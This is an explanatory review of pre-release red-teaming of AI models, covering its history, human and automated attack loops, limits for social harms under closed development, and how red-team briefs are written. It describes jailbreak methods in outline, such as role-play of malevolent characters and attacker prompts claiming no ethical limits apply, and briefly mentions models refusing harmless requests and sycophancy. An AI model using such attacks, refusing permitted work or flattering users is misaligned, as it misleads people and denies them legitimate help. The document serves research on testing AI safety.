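# Red-teaming AI models before release, and its limits for social harms when development is closed

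## What pre-release red-teaming is and which harms are at issue

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail so that the people responsible for it can find and fix its flaws. Developers of generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, red-team their own models. Testers act as hostile or careless users and try to draw out replies that the developer does not want the public to get. Pre-release red-teaming happens before the public can use the model. Most large developers now do some of it, and regulators have relied on it as a safeguard. People disagree about whether it works as well for harms to society as it does for bad replies.

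### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points to an older precedent, the Devil's Advocate, an office that the Catholic church set up in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

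The Pentagon used red teams for two different jobs, playing the enemy and arguing against its own side. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, covered both in its 2003 report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. After the intelligence failures of those years, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learned to challenge the assumptions in their own plans.

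Computer security mostly took over the first job. The National Security Agency had teams attacking classified US systems in the 1980s, and hired groups called "tiger teams" did much the same for other organisations. NIST, the US standards agency, still defines a *red team* in its glossary as people permitted to imitate an adversary's attack in order to improve the defence.

Researchers red-teamed language models, the programs behind chatbots, in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one model to attack another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack models by hand. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked commercial chatbots at the hacker conference DEF CON, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI that mentioned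 red-teaming eight times. The order, which a later administration rescinded, defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticised this definition as strikingly vague because it didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part or what to do with the findings.

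Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as critical thinking about a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, and that AI companies have narrowed it to testing a model they have already built. This history is a little one-sided, since red teams also imitated the enemy from the start. But they are right that AI companies adopted only the adversarial part, so a team assigned to provoke bad replies has no occasion to ask whether the product is a good idea.

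### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, whereas a red-teamer adapts each question to the model's last answer. This can change the assessment of a model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier tried a simple safety measure: putting fourteen sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's input. It made the model much less toxic on fixed prompts. But when Ganguli and colleagues let people attack such a model live, they saw no discernible difference between it and a model without the measure. They guessed that the fixed prompts were less hostile than people are.

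An audit is broader than either, since auditors may examine the company's documents and governance as well as test the system. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system, with permission, and report the holes they used. An AI red-teamer usually doesn't break into anything. They can type into the same chat box as any customer and look for failures in the model's replies. These failures are harder to judge than whether a penetration tester reached the files, because sensible people can disagree about whether, for example, a joke is harmful.

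In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of real users and compares what they do, such as how often they return. The company cannot run this test until people outside it have the product. The test compares averages on a metric the company chose, whereas a red team looks for bad cases, including rare ones.

### A session with human testers

Anthropic's 2022 study is old, but it includes all the basic parts of a manual red-teaming exercise, and the researchers described it in unusual detail. The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

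Each worker first read instructions that asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly, suggested some topics and warned about upsetting material. The researchers thought "harmful" was too subjective to define, so they left its meaning to each worker. The worker wrote a short note on the planned attack, then opened a conversation. At each turn the assistant produced two replies, which gave the worker two chances to find a harmful one, and the worker marked the more harmful of the two. After about four turns the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations.

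To make the assistant less harmful, Ganguli and colleagues then trained a separate model on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so that it could score how harmless a reply was. They used the scores in two versions of the assistant. One drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two that scored best. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards outputs with high scores.

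In all the workers made 38,961 attacks on twelve models, in three sizes and with four levels of protection. On the harmlessness scores, the models with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and the other kinds showed no such trend. The assistants that filtered their own drafts were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers suspected that this was partly because they dodged the question. None of these results carries over to current models, which are far larger and go through very different training. What the study still offers is a close look at what a crowd does when someone pays it to misbehave, and some of that is not encouraging:

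- About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. A few workers used fill-in-the-blank templates, which is a sensible way to earn more per hour and a poor way to explore a model.
- Three reviewers re-read a sample of 1,000 conversations and often disagreed with the attackers, and with each other, about which attacks had worked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the score was 0.32. Reducing the question to a yes or no and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55.
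- No one attacked the models' ability to write computer code, although code was part of their training data. Anthropic's own staff meanwhile found a whole family of attacks, based on asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, that was missing from the published data.
- Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, none was under 25.

Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common subjects the workers chose in the 2022 study. Of the five most common kinds of attack, the workers had relatively more success with non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. The researchers thought this might be because those attacks were subtler.

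### The automated loop

Paying people is slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming one AI model writes the test prompts for another, and a third usually scores the replies. Perez and colleagues built the basic version:

1. The attacker model writes a large number of questions, from a short instruction.
2. The target model answers each of them.
3. The judge model reads question and answer and estimates whether the answer is offensive.
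4. The researchers collect the failures, look for patterns, and use them to train or prompt the attacker to write more questions of the kind that worked.

The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on a model named Gopher. An attacker model that had not been trained on which questions succeed wrote a first batch of 500,000, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but the attacker achieved this by repeating one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". An attacker trained to maximize its score can stop exploring, which is a serious defect in a method meant to find problems nobody thought of. Perez and colleagues dealt with this by using several attackers, some tuned to ask varied questions and others to draw offensive replies.

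They also acknowledged that flaws in the attacker or the judge limit what the loop can find. A biased attacker will seldom ask about some groups of people, and a judge that doesn't recognise a kind of harm will pass it every time, unnoticed. They recommended using the method alongside human testers. The two do seem to ask different kinds of questions. In a set written by paid human attackers, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% in the first automated batch.

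In later loops, the attacker receives the target's answer and often a score from the judge, then rewrites its prompt and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Published research has moved heavily toward automation. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual. Those figures count public papers and reports, so they may not match what companies do in private. Automated methods still involve people, because somebody writes the attacker's instructions. These typically open by giving the attacker a role and a goal, and often tell it that no ethical limits apply, while human testers frequently get a list of things they must not do.

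Either procedure usually produces an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that led to a reply judged to be a failure. This rate depends as much on the judge as on the model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A judge that only looks for the wording of a refusal counts this as a successful attack, though a human reader may well see a harmless joke.

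### Where harms show

As with the joke, text alone seldom settles whether there is a harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 works and describes harm as something people experience once a system is in use, arising from "the interplay of technical system components and societal power dynamics". It lists five types: demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair distribution of resources, systems that work worse for some people, harm between persons such as harassment, and damage to society at large. A sociotechnical harm therefore arises from a system together with the people who use it and the setting in which they use it, and cannot be identified by examining the system alone.

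Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, take the same idea from safety engineering. Engineers once checked each component of a plant and added up the results. This method fails where people and software interact freely, because the danger can lie in the interaction. In their example, misinformation, a tester can measure how often a model states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. Whether public trust suffers depends on things like the presence of fact-checkers. They therefore call for evaluation at three layers: what the system can do, what happens between it and its users, and how it affects the larger systems around it.

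Sorting harms by where they appear makes a red-team exercise easier to follow, because that determines what a tester has to examine.

Some harms are visible in a single reply. For example, the chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. One transcript is enough to prove that this happened, and a developer can start on a fix the same day.

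Other harms show only when someone compares the replies different people get. Suppose one patient asks about a medicine in English and gets a careful answer, and another asks the same thing in Hausa and gets a vague one. Neither transcript looks like a failure on its own. Testers can find this before release if they think to set up the comparison, and Weidinger and colleagues list uneven performance across languages as something that tests of a model's output can measure. Perez and colleagues automated a related comparison and found, by averaging over many questions, that their chatbot spoke of some groups more offensively than of others.

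Other harms emerge over a long relationship with one user. For example, a lonely person might talk to a companion chatbot every evening for six months and see less and less of their friends, even though every reply is kind. Weidinger and colleagues mention growing isolation as a hypothesis, which researchers could check only by following people over time. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, can work the same way, because flattery that matters little in one answer might do harm over a year. Most conversations in Anthropic's study, however, lasted only one to four turns.

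Finally, some harms appear only across society. If thousands of writers ask the same model for a plot and all get equally decent ones, the stories that reach readers still grow more alike, and no individual user could report this as a fault. Weidinger and colleagues say this sameness in knowledge and creative work may emerge only when very many people use a system.

These categories overlap, and misinformation could fall into all four. The later kinds of harm can also be partly foreseen before release. Weidinger and colleagues hold that tests of a model's output can give early warning of them, and that forecasts and experience with comparable technologies help too. Someone still has to recognise the warning, so it matters who gets to look.

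### What "closed" means

In closed development, outsiders can examine the model before release only on the developer's terms, or not at all. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six levels of access, though people often speak of only two, open and closed. Its examples date from 2018 to 2022, but the levels are still useful.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer gains or risks |
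|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond seeing outputs the developer selects | Google's Imagen | Most control; only the developer can study the system |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Time to study effects between steps; a leak can cut it short |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | Midjourney | A broad public can try it; outside research stays shallow |
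| Cloud or API (a connection for other software) | Send requests by program, sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 | More research, with use still traceable |
| Downloadable | Run the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B | Thorough research; users can strip out the safety controls |
| Fully open | Inspect everything, training data included | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Widest scrutiny; least control over misuse |

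Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, but does not claim that more open is always better. Openness helps audits and outside research and spreads power more widely, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. Developers can also limit several of these levels of access to people they approve. Access depends on more than permission, however. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds resourcing, usability and utility, since a model that is free to download is little use to a community group without the computers or skills to run it.

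Solaiman's levels describe a system at its release, but red-teaming happens before then. Anyone could try ChatGPT, a hosted service, from its first public day, but until then outsiders could examine it only if OpenAI agreed. Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher half a million times. Gopher is one of Solaiman's examples of a fully closed system, so researchers elsewhere could read about the 18,444 offensive replies but could not return to the model to look for what the judge had missed.

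Critics say that this kind of red-teaming is poor at finding subtle social harms, especially when people outside the company cannot examine the model. The research institute Data & Society was among the early critics.

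## The case against closed red-teaming, and the defence

In October 2023 Friedler, Singh and colleagues set out Data & Society's case in a short policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. They had interviewed people in the field and watched the DEF CON exercise that August. They concluded that red-teaming works well for finding specific weaknesses in a technical system, but can't effectively assess or reduce the harms that arise once people use it in ordinary life.

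Most of their reasoning is in two lists of conditions, those under which red-teaming works and those under which it doesn't. The entries match closely enough to set side by side.

| Red-teaming works when | It doesn't work when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are well defined | The outcomes are complex or contested | Everyone agrees that leaking a credit card number is a flaw, but people will argue about whether an answer was "fair" |
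| Outside groups have full access and can read the findings | The process and the system are closed to outsiders | Openness builds trust and lets others learn from the tests, while insiders may be too close to the system to imagine unexpected failures |
| It is part of a broader assessment | People treat it as a seal of approval | Testers learn only how the system handles the tests they gave it |
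| Someone has committed plans and resources to act on the results | Nobody has | Finding a flaw is useless if no one has the power or the budget to fix it |

Friedler and colleagues want red-teaming used alongside external audits, public consultation and algorithmic impact assessments, which study whom a system may affect and how. Three of the five, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, had been blunter two months earlier in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (2023). They wrote that red-teaming "is not a plan", because it only finds flaws in plans that somebody else has to make. They argued that a technical exercise could help with one of the five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, that systems should be safe and effective. They thought it could not satisfy the other four, which are protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation,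 and a human alternative to the machine.

### The argument in premises

The brief offers advice to policymakers and doesn't number its steps, but the objection to closed red-teaming rests on three premises:

1. An exercise finds only the failures that its testers look for and recognise.
2. Many social harms depend on context and on norms that people dispute, so a company's own testers often fail to recognise them.
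3. In closed development, the people who would recognise these harms cannot examine the model or check the developer's account of the tests.

If all three hold, closed exercises will tend to miss such harms, and their results will give outsiders only weak assurance.

Testers find only what they look for, and they often look in few places. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found that crowdsourced testers, who were short of time, concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Harder ones may not have been tested at all. Automated judges miss harms for a similar reason, since they were trained on existing datasets that cover only some kinds of offence.

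Instructions can narrow the search further. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 Data & Society report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants, most of them conducted in 2023. One practitioner said that testers who are given a list of known harms rely on it even when they are free to look elsewhere. The same person compared red-teaming to a Covid antigen test, because a positive result very likely indicates a problem but a negative result doesn't rule one out.

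The claim that company testers often fail to recognise social harms is easier to dispute, though it has a sound basis. Feffer and colleagues distinguish dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what the harm is and how much it matters, from consentive risks, such as leaking private data, where they agree. Testers also need the right knowledge to recognise some harms. For example, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got only generalities. Someone who had never heard of the place would have had trouble saying what was missing.

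Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in content moderation, where social media platforms decide which posts to remove. Platforms at first left these decisions to engineers and other employees, and an early rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees were not much like the users, and they often underestimated harms to women, to marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and to people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities. Companies often learned of their mistakes from user complaints and the press. AI developers now worry about very similar categories of content, and many also began by relying on their own staff.

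The parallel is suggestive, but Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, not an empirical study, and although they work at Microsoft, they used no internal information. A company can also hire people who know what its engineers don't. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues object that most of these experts came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services. A company could address that objection by choosing different experts while keeping its red-teaming closed. Friedler and colleagues themselves say only that a closed exercise needs "extra care" to include people far enough removed from the system's creation.

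The lack of outside checking does more certain damage. The public saw specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, and only one team released its full set of attacks. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so it was hard to tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Outsiders can't distinguish a superb red team from a lazy one under these conditions, so secrecy alone makes the assurance weak, however skilled the testers are. The think tank IAPS took up this point in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, which recommends giving external testers sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources.

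### Is the method at fault, or the secrecy?

Friedler and colleagues make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that red-teaming is poorly suited to assessing social harms, even when anyone can take part. They call it less effective than other approaches for subtle sociotechnical problems, and not an effective way to assess something like fairness. The second is that the problem is that red-teaming is closed. They say an exercise is more likely to be thorough and to uncover unexpected failures if it has outside access, public findings and an open process.

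The red-teaming method and the closed development could both be at fault, but the two problems call for different policies. Wider access is the remedy for closure. If the method is at fault, though, wider access would mean more people running the wrong test, and the money would do more good in impact assessments or studies of real users.

The best evidence against red-teaming would be an open exercise, with varied testers, plenty of time and full access, that still missed social harms which another method then found in the same model. Friedler and colleagues have no such case. The DEF CON exercise was open to thousands of people, but the organisers fixed the list of harms beforehand, so a failure to find unexpected harms there is stronger evidence against the exercise's design than against red-teaming.

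There are still good reasons to expect closed red-teaming to miss some social harms. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", since testers, unlike most customers, behave like adversaries. An expert in auditing algorithms gave the example of a model that draws every nurse as a white woman. How much this matters depends on whether people use the model to make pictures of nurses, which a red team can't observe before release.

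To show that closed development is the problem, someone would have to give a company's red team and a group of outsiders the same unreleased model, access and time. If the outsiders found social harms that the company's team had missed, the critics would have a strong case. The nearest thing in the 2025 report is Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in July 2023. Its organisers asked people to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. The prompt "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Anyone familiar with the stereotype could have found this without special access.

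That result supports inviting more people in but doesn't settle the case, because Singh and colleagues report no comparison with what the developers' own testers had found. It also counts against the strongest version of the complaint about the method, because ordinary prompting did find a social harm. The harm was fairly subtle, since nothing in the request was offensive. The complaint is more convincing about measuring a harm or tracking it over time than about finding an example.

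### "Security theater"

Security theater means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues used the phrase in 2024, after comparing the six exercises and surveying 104 research papers. Their exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON event. They found that people used the one word for activities that differed in at least four respects:

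- **Purpose.** The testers of one Claude model looked for risks to national security. More often the aim was as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour.
- **The thing under test.** Most testers could only send requests to a model from outside, while some experts got versions without the safety guardrails.
- **Setting.** Two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.
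- **What followed.** Reporting had no common standard, and neither did the fixes. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

A company that says it has red-teamed its model may therefore mean half a year of expert work or an afternoon of crowdwork. Feffer and colleagues criticize this vagueness. They say that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on security theater, though they allow that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. Their evidence consists of what developers chose to disclose, so it can't show that the private work is bad, but it does show that regulators shouldn't accept the word "red-teaming" by itself.

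The critics want different corrections. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues think this is too much effort on content that may be acceptable in some contexts, and they point out that one side effect is models refusing harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke. Gillespie and colleagues worry instead that a lot of red-teaming focuses on speculative threats to humanity's existence and neglects present harms.

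The number of papers doesn't show which side is right. Feffer and colleagues also class questions about bomb-making as dissentive, so a good deal of the material in the 69 papers has nothing to do with stereotypes or discrimination.

### What happens to the findings

A red team can find the right problem without anything changing as a result. The people Singh and colleagues interviewed described several ways this can happen, and much of the 2025 report concerns the organisation around the test.

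The simplest objection is that companies rarely told the consultants they hired what became of their findings. One tester learned that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters and thought the content policy might also change, but never found out whether either changed as a result. A security specialist called red-teaming exercises "kind of a waste of time" if the developer has no process for feeding the results back.

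Confidentiality agreements can also keep a finding from the company itself. Some contractors expected to speak or write publicly about a safety issue later, and feared that if they raised it with their client first, going public would breach the agreement. So they often said nothing to the one organisation that could fix the problem. The agreements are meant to protect the developer, but this effect gives companies a selfish reason to loosen them.

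Even a well-informed developer may struggle to reduce harms. An engineer who trains models explained that the people who know how to reduce a harm work far from the product's users, while those with the power to do so work close to them. The engineer could change the training data but had no control over what a customer later did with the model. A governance expert added that no patch can permanently fix a flaw in an AI model as it can in other software. Retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so developers may respond to a finding with a small adjustment and leave larger changes for the next model.

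Singh and colleagues conclude that a red team should examine the company as well as the model, as military and security teams often do. One veteran said the job was to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, never to attack models. Majumdar and colleagues turn this idea into a seven-stage scheme, from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The scheme fits the older meaning of red-teaming well, but it would be demanding for a company that has already decided to build the product.

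### The defence

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. They hesitate to share unfinished models, and many practitioners think they need confidentiality agreements to feel comfortable doing so. Abolishing the agreements might reduce outsiders' access.

Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it also helps those who would exploit it. Requiring companies to publish everything could weaken the tests, since companies that must reveal their failures have a motive to make the tests easy. Singh and colleagues cite organisations that took machines offline before a security test to avoid failing it. For high-risk flaws, they favour coordinated disclosure, a compromise from computer security in which the finder tells the developer first and allows time for a fix before telling the public.

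Early access also creates a risk of misuse. OpenAI has given expert testers models at various stages of training, some before it had added safety measures, to learn what the models could do without them. Models without those measures are the most informative for testers and presumably also the most useful to criminals. If a company also handed over the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, it could not take them back once someone had passed them on. But testers can work on the company's own servers without holding the weights. The risk is therefore a reason to choose testers carefully and control how they connect, but a poor reason to exclude outsiders altogether.

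These arguments are strongest where the finding itself is dangerous. Anthropic withheld the details of its national security tests of Claude 2, and few people would want it to publish them. The security case for secrecy is weak for most findings about social harms. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning that a chatbot gives vaguer medical advice in Hausa than in English. Some social findings do carry a risk, such as a prompt that reliably produces targeted harassment.

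Developers can also reply that they never claimed as much for red-teaming as their critics suppose. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, submitted in February 2024, describes red-teaming as insufficient by itself for measuring risk, because it doesn't establish how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Expert testing aims for breadth rather than depth, and both the model and the products that other companies build on it may change after the test. OpenAI treats the findings as "seeds" for a fuller evaluation, in which staff generate more examples of a problem and experts label them. Friedler and colleagues would agree with nearly all of this.

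The two sides would disagree about social harms. OpenAI lists cultural biases and region-specific political content among the subjects suited to red-teaming, because testers need to know the context to judge them. It cites the testing of GPT-4(V), a model that interprets images, for people with low vision. It also says that its testers consider harmless requests that lead to harmful answers, and factors outside the system.

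The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a test. An expert on Nigerian politics may well spot a biased answer about Nigeria, which is what OpenAI wants from red-teaming. But the expert could not certify that the model is fair to Nigerians, the kind of judgment that Friedler and colleagues say red-teaming can't support. OpenAI's submission describes its methods but gives no results showing how many social harms they caught.

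### Cases where it helped

The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied are the best general evidence for the defence. In each one, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Cases in which testers found a social harm and the company then made changes are harder to document, because companies seldom publish every step from a finding to a fix.

DeepMind's work on Gopher is one of the clearer examples of tracing offensive output to its cause. After their automated attacks drew offensive replies from the chatbot, the researchers found that a single offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in its training data. They recommended removing it before any future training. If they had only received a complaint about one rude answer, they would probably have filtered that answer instead.

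Image generators are a less clear example. OpenAI used expert red-teamers to look for bias and other risks in DALL·E 2, and published its assessment in April 2022. In the system card for the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI warned users that the model tended to produce stereotyped pictures, which let them plan around the problem. Some image systems now also add words to a user's request, so that "doctor" may become "female doctor" or "Black doctor". Singh and colleagues interviewed an auditing expert who considered this a reasonable fix, but they don't trace it to any one red-team finding.

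In its 2022 study, Anthropic went further and used the crowdworkers' judgments about hate speech and other harms to train the model.

In all of these cases the harm was visible in a single reply or a batch of pictures, where a red team is most likely to see it. Even for harms this visible, the fix can go wrong. Google had its Gemini model add diversity terms to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men. When users asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers in February 2024, Gemini drew them as a multiracial group.

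## Choosing the harms to look for and writing the instructions

Before testers attack a model, someone has to decide which harms they will look for and write their instructions, called a brief. A brief usually starts as a vague worry about the product and has to become clear enough for a stranger to act on.

Suppose a company is about to release a career-advice chatbot. Users paste in a CV, describe what they want and ask which jobs to apply for. An employee worries that the chatbot may steer graduates of less prestigious universities toward lesser jobs. Nobody could see this in a single conversation, because a graduate who gets a friendly, sensible answer suggesting assistant posts never learns that the chatbot suggested analyst posts to someone with the same grades from a famous university.

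The company is hypothetical, but the worry is reasonable. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), researchers asked language models to recommend universities to applicants of different social classes. A Mistral model recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to the "low-class" profiles, and other models showed the same tendency. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on hiring in which models kept favouring prestigious degrees even after training had reduced their demographic biases. A developer who has dealt with racial and gender bias may therefore still have this problem.

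### From a worry to a brief

"Steers people toward lesser jobs" is too vague to test, so the team needs a version it can check against transcripts. One such version is that when two CVs differ only in the university, the chatbot recommends jobs with lower pay or less responsibility to the graduate of the less prestigious one.

The team also has to decide which universities count as less prestigious. A list drawn up in London will probably cover English universities well and Nigerian ones badly. The team then has to choose realistic situations to test. Some users will paste in a tidy CV, while others will mention their college in passing or ask whether they are aiming too high, and the chatbot may treat them differently.

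Defining failure is harder. Suppose a chatbot listing possible employers warns a user that one bank hires mostly from five universities. If the warning is true, it is useful, and a tester who marks it as bias would be penalizing an honest answer. Silently leaving the bank off the list would be worse, because the user couldn't decide for herself whether to apply. Testers will judge such cases differently unless someone decides beforehand how to judge them. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that even deciding that an attack has failed requires a standard, since somebody has to choose how long testers should keep trying.

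Time and money limit red-teaming. In a 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that exercises with human testers lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's time. Small rules can also limit what testers try. Meta once capped their messages at 30 words, too few to paste in a CV.

### Open briefs and narrow briefs

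An open brief lets testers choose which harms to look for. Anthropic used one in 2022 when it asked crowdworkers to make an assistant behave badly. A narrow brief names the harm and often the group it affects.

The main argument for an open brief is that nobody can list a harm they haven't thought of. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that very prescriptive targets discourage testers from thinking beyond the expected risks, and finding unexpected risks is much of the reason for having a red team. They also give the main argument for a narrow brief, which is that a system can look non-discriminatory merely because nobody asked the red team to look for discrimination. Without instructions, few testers would spend a short session comparing the advice that graduates of two universities receive. A narrow brief also makes it easier to agree on the results and to repeat the test on the next model.

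A team can write many narrow briefs and spread them evenly across subjects. *STAR* (2024) describes a template whose blanks a program fills with a rule from the developer's content policy and up to two demographic labels, such as race and gender. One tester might have to get the model to produce a stereotype about women, and the next a stereotype about Black women. This keeps testers from concentrating on the same few subjects, though groups missing from the designers' labels still get no attention.

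Another solution is to consult people about which harms to look for before writing the brief, then give testers specific targets. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this when it tested models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, experts from each participating country first worked out in online workshops how stereotypes appear there. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* records that teams from nine countries then tested four models in English and regional languages. This approach takes longer than copying a list of harms, but the list comes from people who know them. For the career-advice chatbot, it would mean talking to graduates and careers advisers first. The experts can still overlook a harm, so it makes sense to leave some testing time without set targets.

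### How much the wording matters

Psychologists speak of a framing effect when people respond differently to the same problem because someone has worded it differently. Feffer and colleagues looked for something similar in red-teaming instructions. They examined the 228 exercises and methods they had collected and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary. Four concern the text itself:

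- how specific the subject is
- how long the instructions are
- whether they include examples
- whether they define the harm

The other nine concern how the exercise is set up: the testers' expertise, the system they test and how they access it, the rules of conduct, the testers' role, the scoring method, the report format, limits on time or queries, whether everyone works at the same time, and incentives. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may differ in almost all of these.

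The researchers then ran an experiment on the text of the instructions:

1. They took five real briefs for human testers. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST, whose brief concerned stereotypes about provincial universities.
2. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels ran from "physical harm" through "loss of life" to step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.
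3. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated procedure refined them. With five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks.
4. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Some replies failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

About one attack in six succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate for each feature of the instructions, in per cent.

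| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Medium specificity | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| High specificity | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
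| With harm definitions | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without harm definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

The overall figures don't show the large differences between harms. Greater detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and loss of autonomy, and the most detailed instructions did best only for psychological harm. Examples almost doubled the rate for loss of autonomy but made little difference for psychological harm. One reason is that models have stronger safeguards on some subjects than on others. On GLM-5.2, which has strong safeguards, attacks from the broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for those that mentioned ricin.

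Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once Feffer and colleagues controlled for the other features. They suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones give it material for a cover story. Medium ones may restrict it without helping much.

They also found that switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different model. So a low success rate may reflect the choice of harm nearly as much as the safety of the model. The researchers conclude that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". They want developers to publish their instructions or, where the exact text would help attackers, describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

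The general conclusion is convincing, but the table's individual results are too uncertain to follow one by one when writing briefs. The results for examples and definitions are the least certain. Whether a brief had them depended on which of the five originals it came from, so the test of examples compares the Anthropic and UK briefs with the other three, and the two groups differed in many other ways. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, a proprietary frontier model they don't name, the effects of examples and definitions were statistically significant only when they didn't control for the original brief. They also tried that company's model as a target. The overall pattern held when they added it to the other five targets, but the length of the brief had no clear effect when they analysed that model alone.

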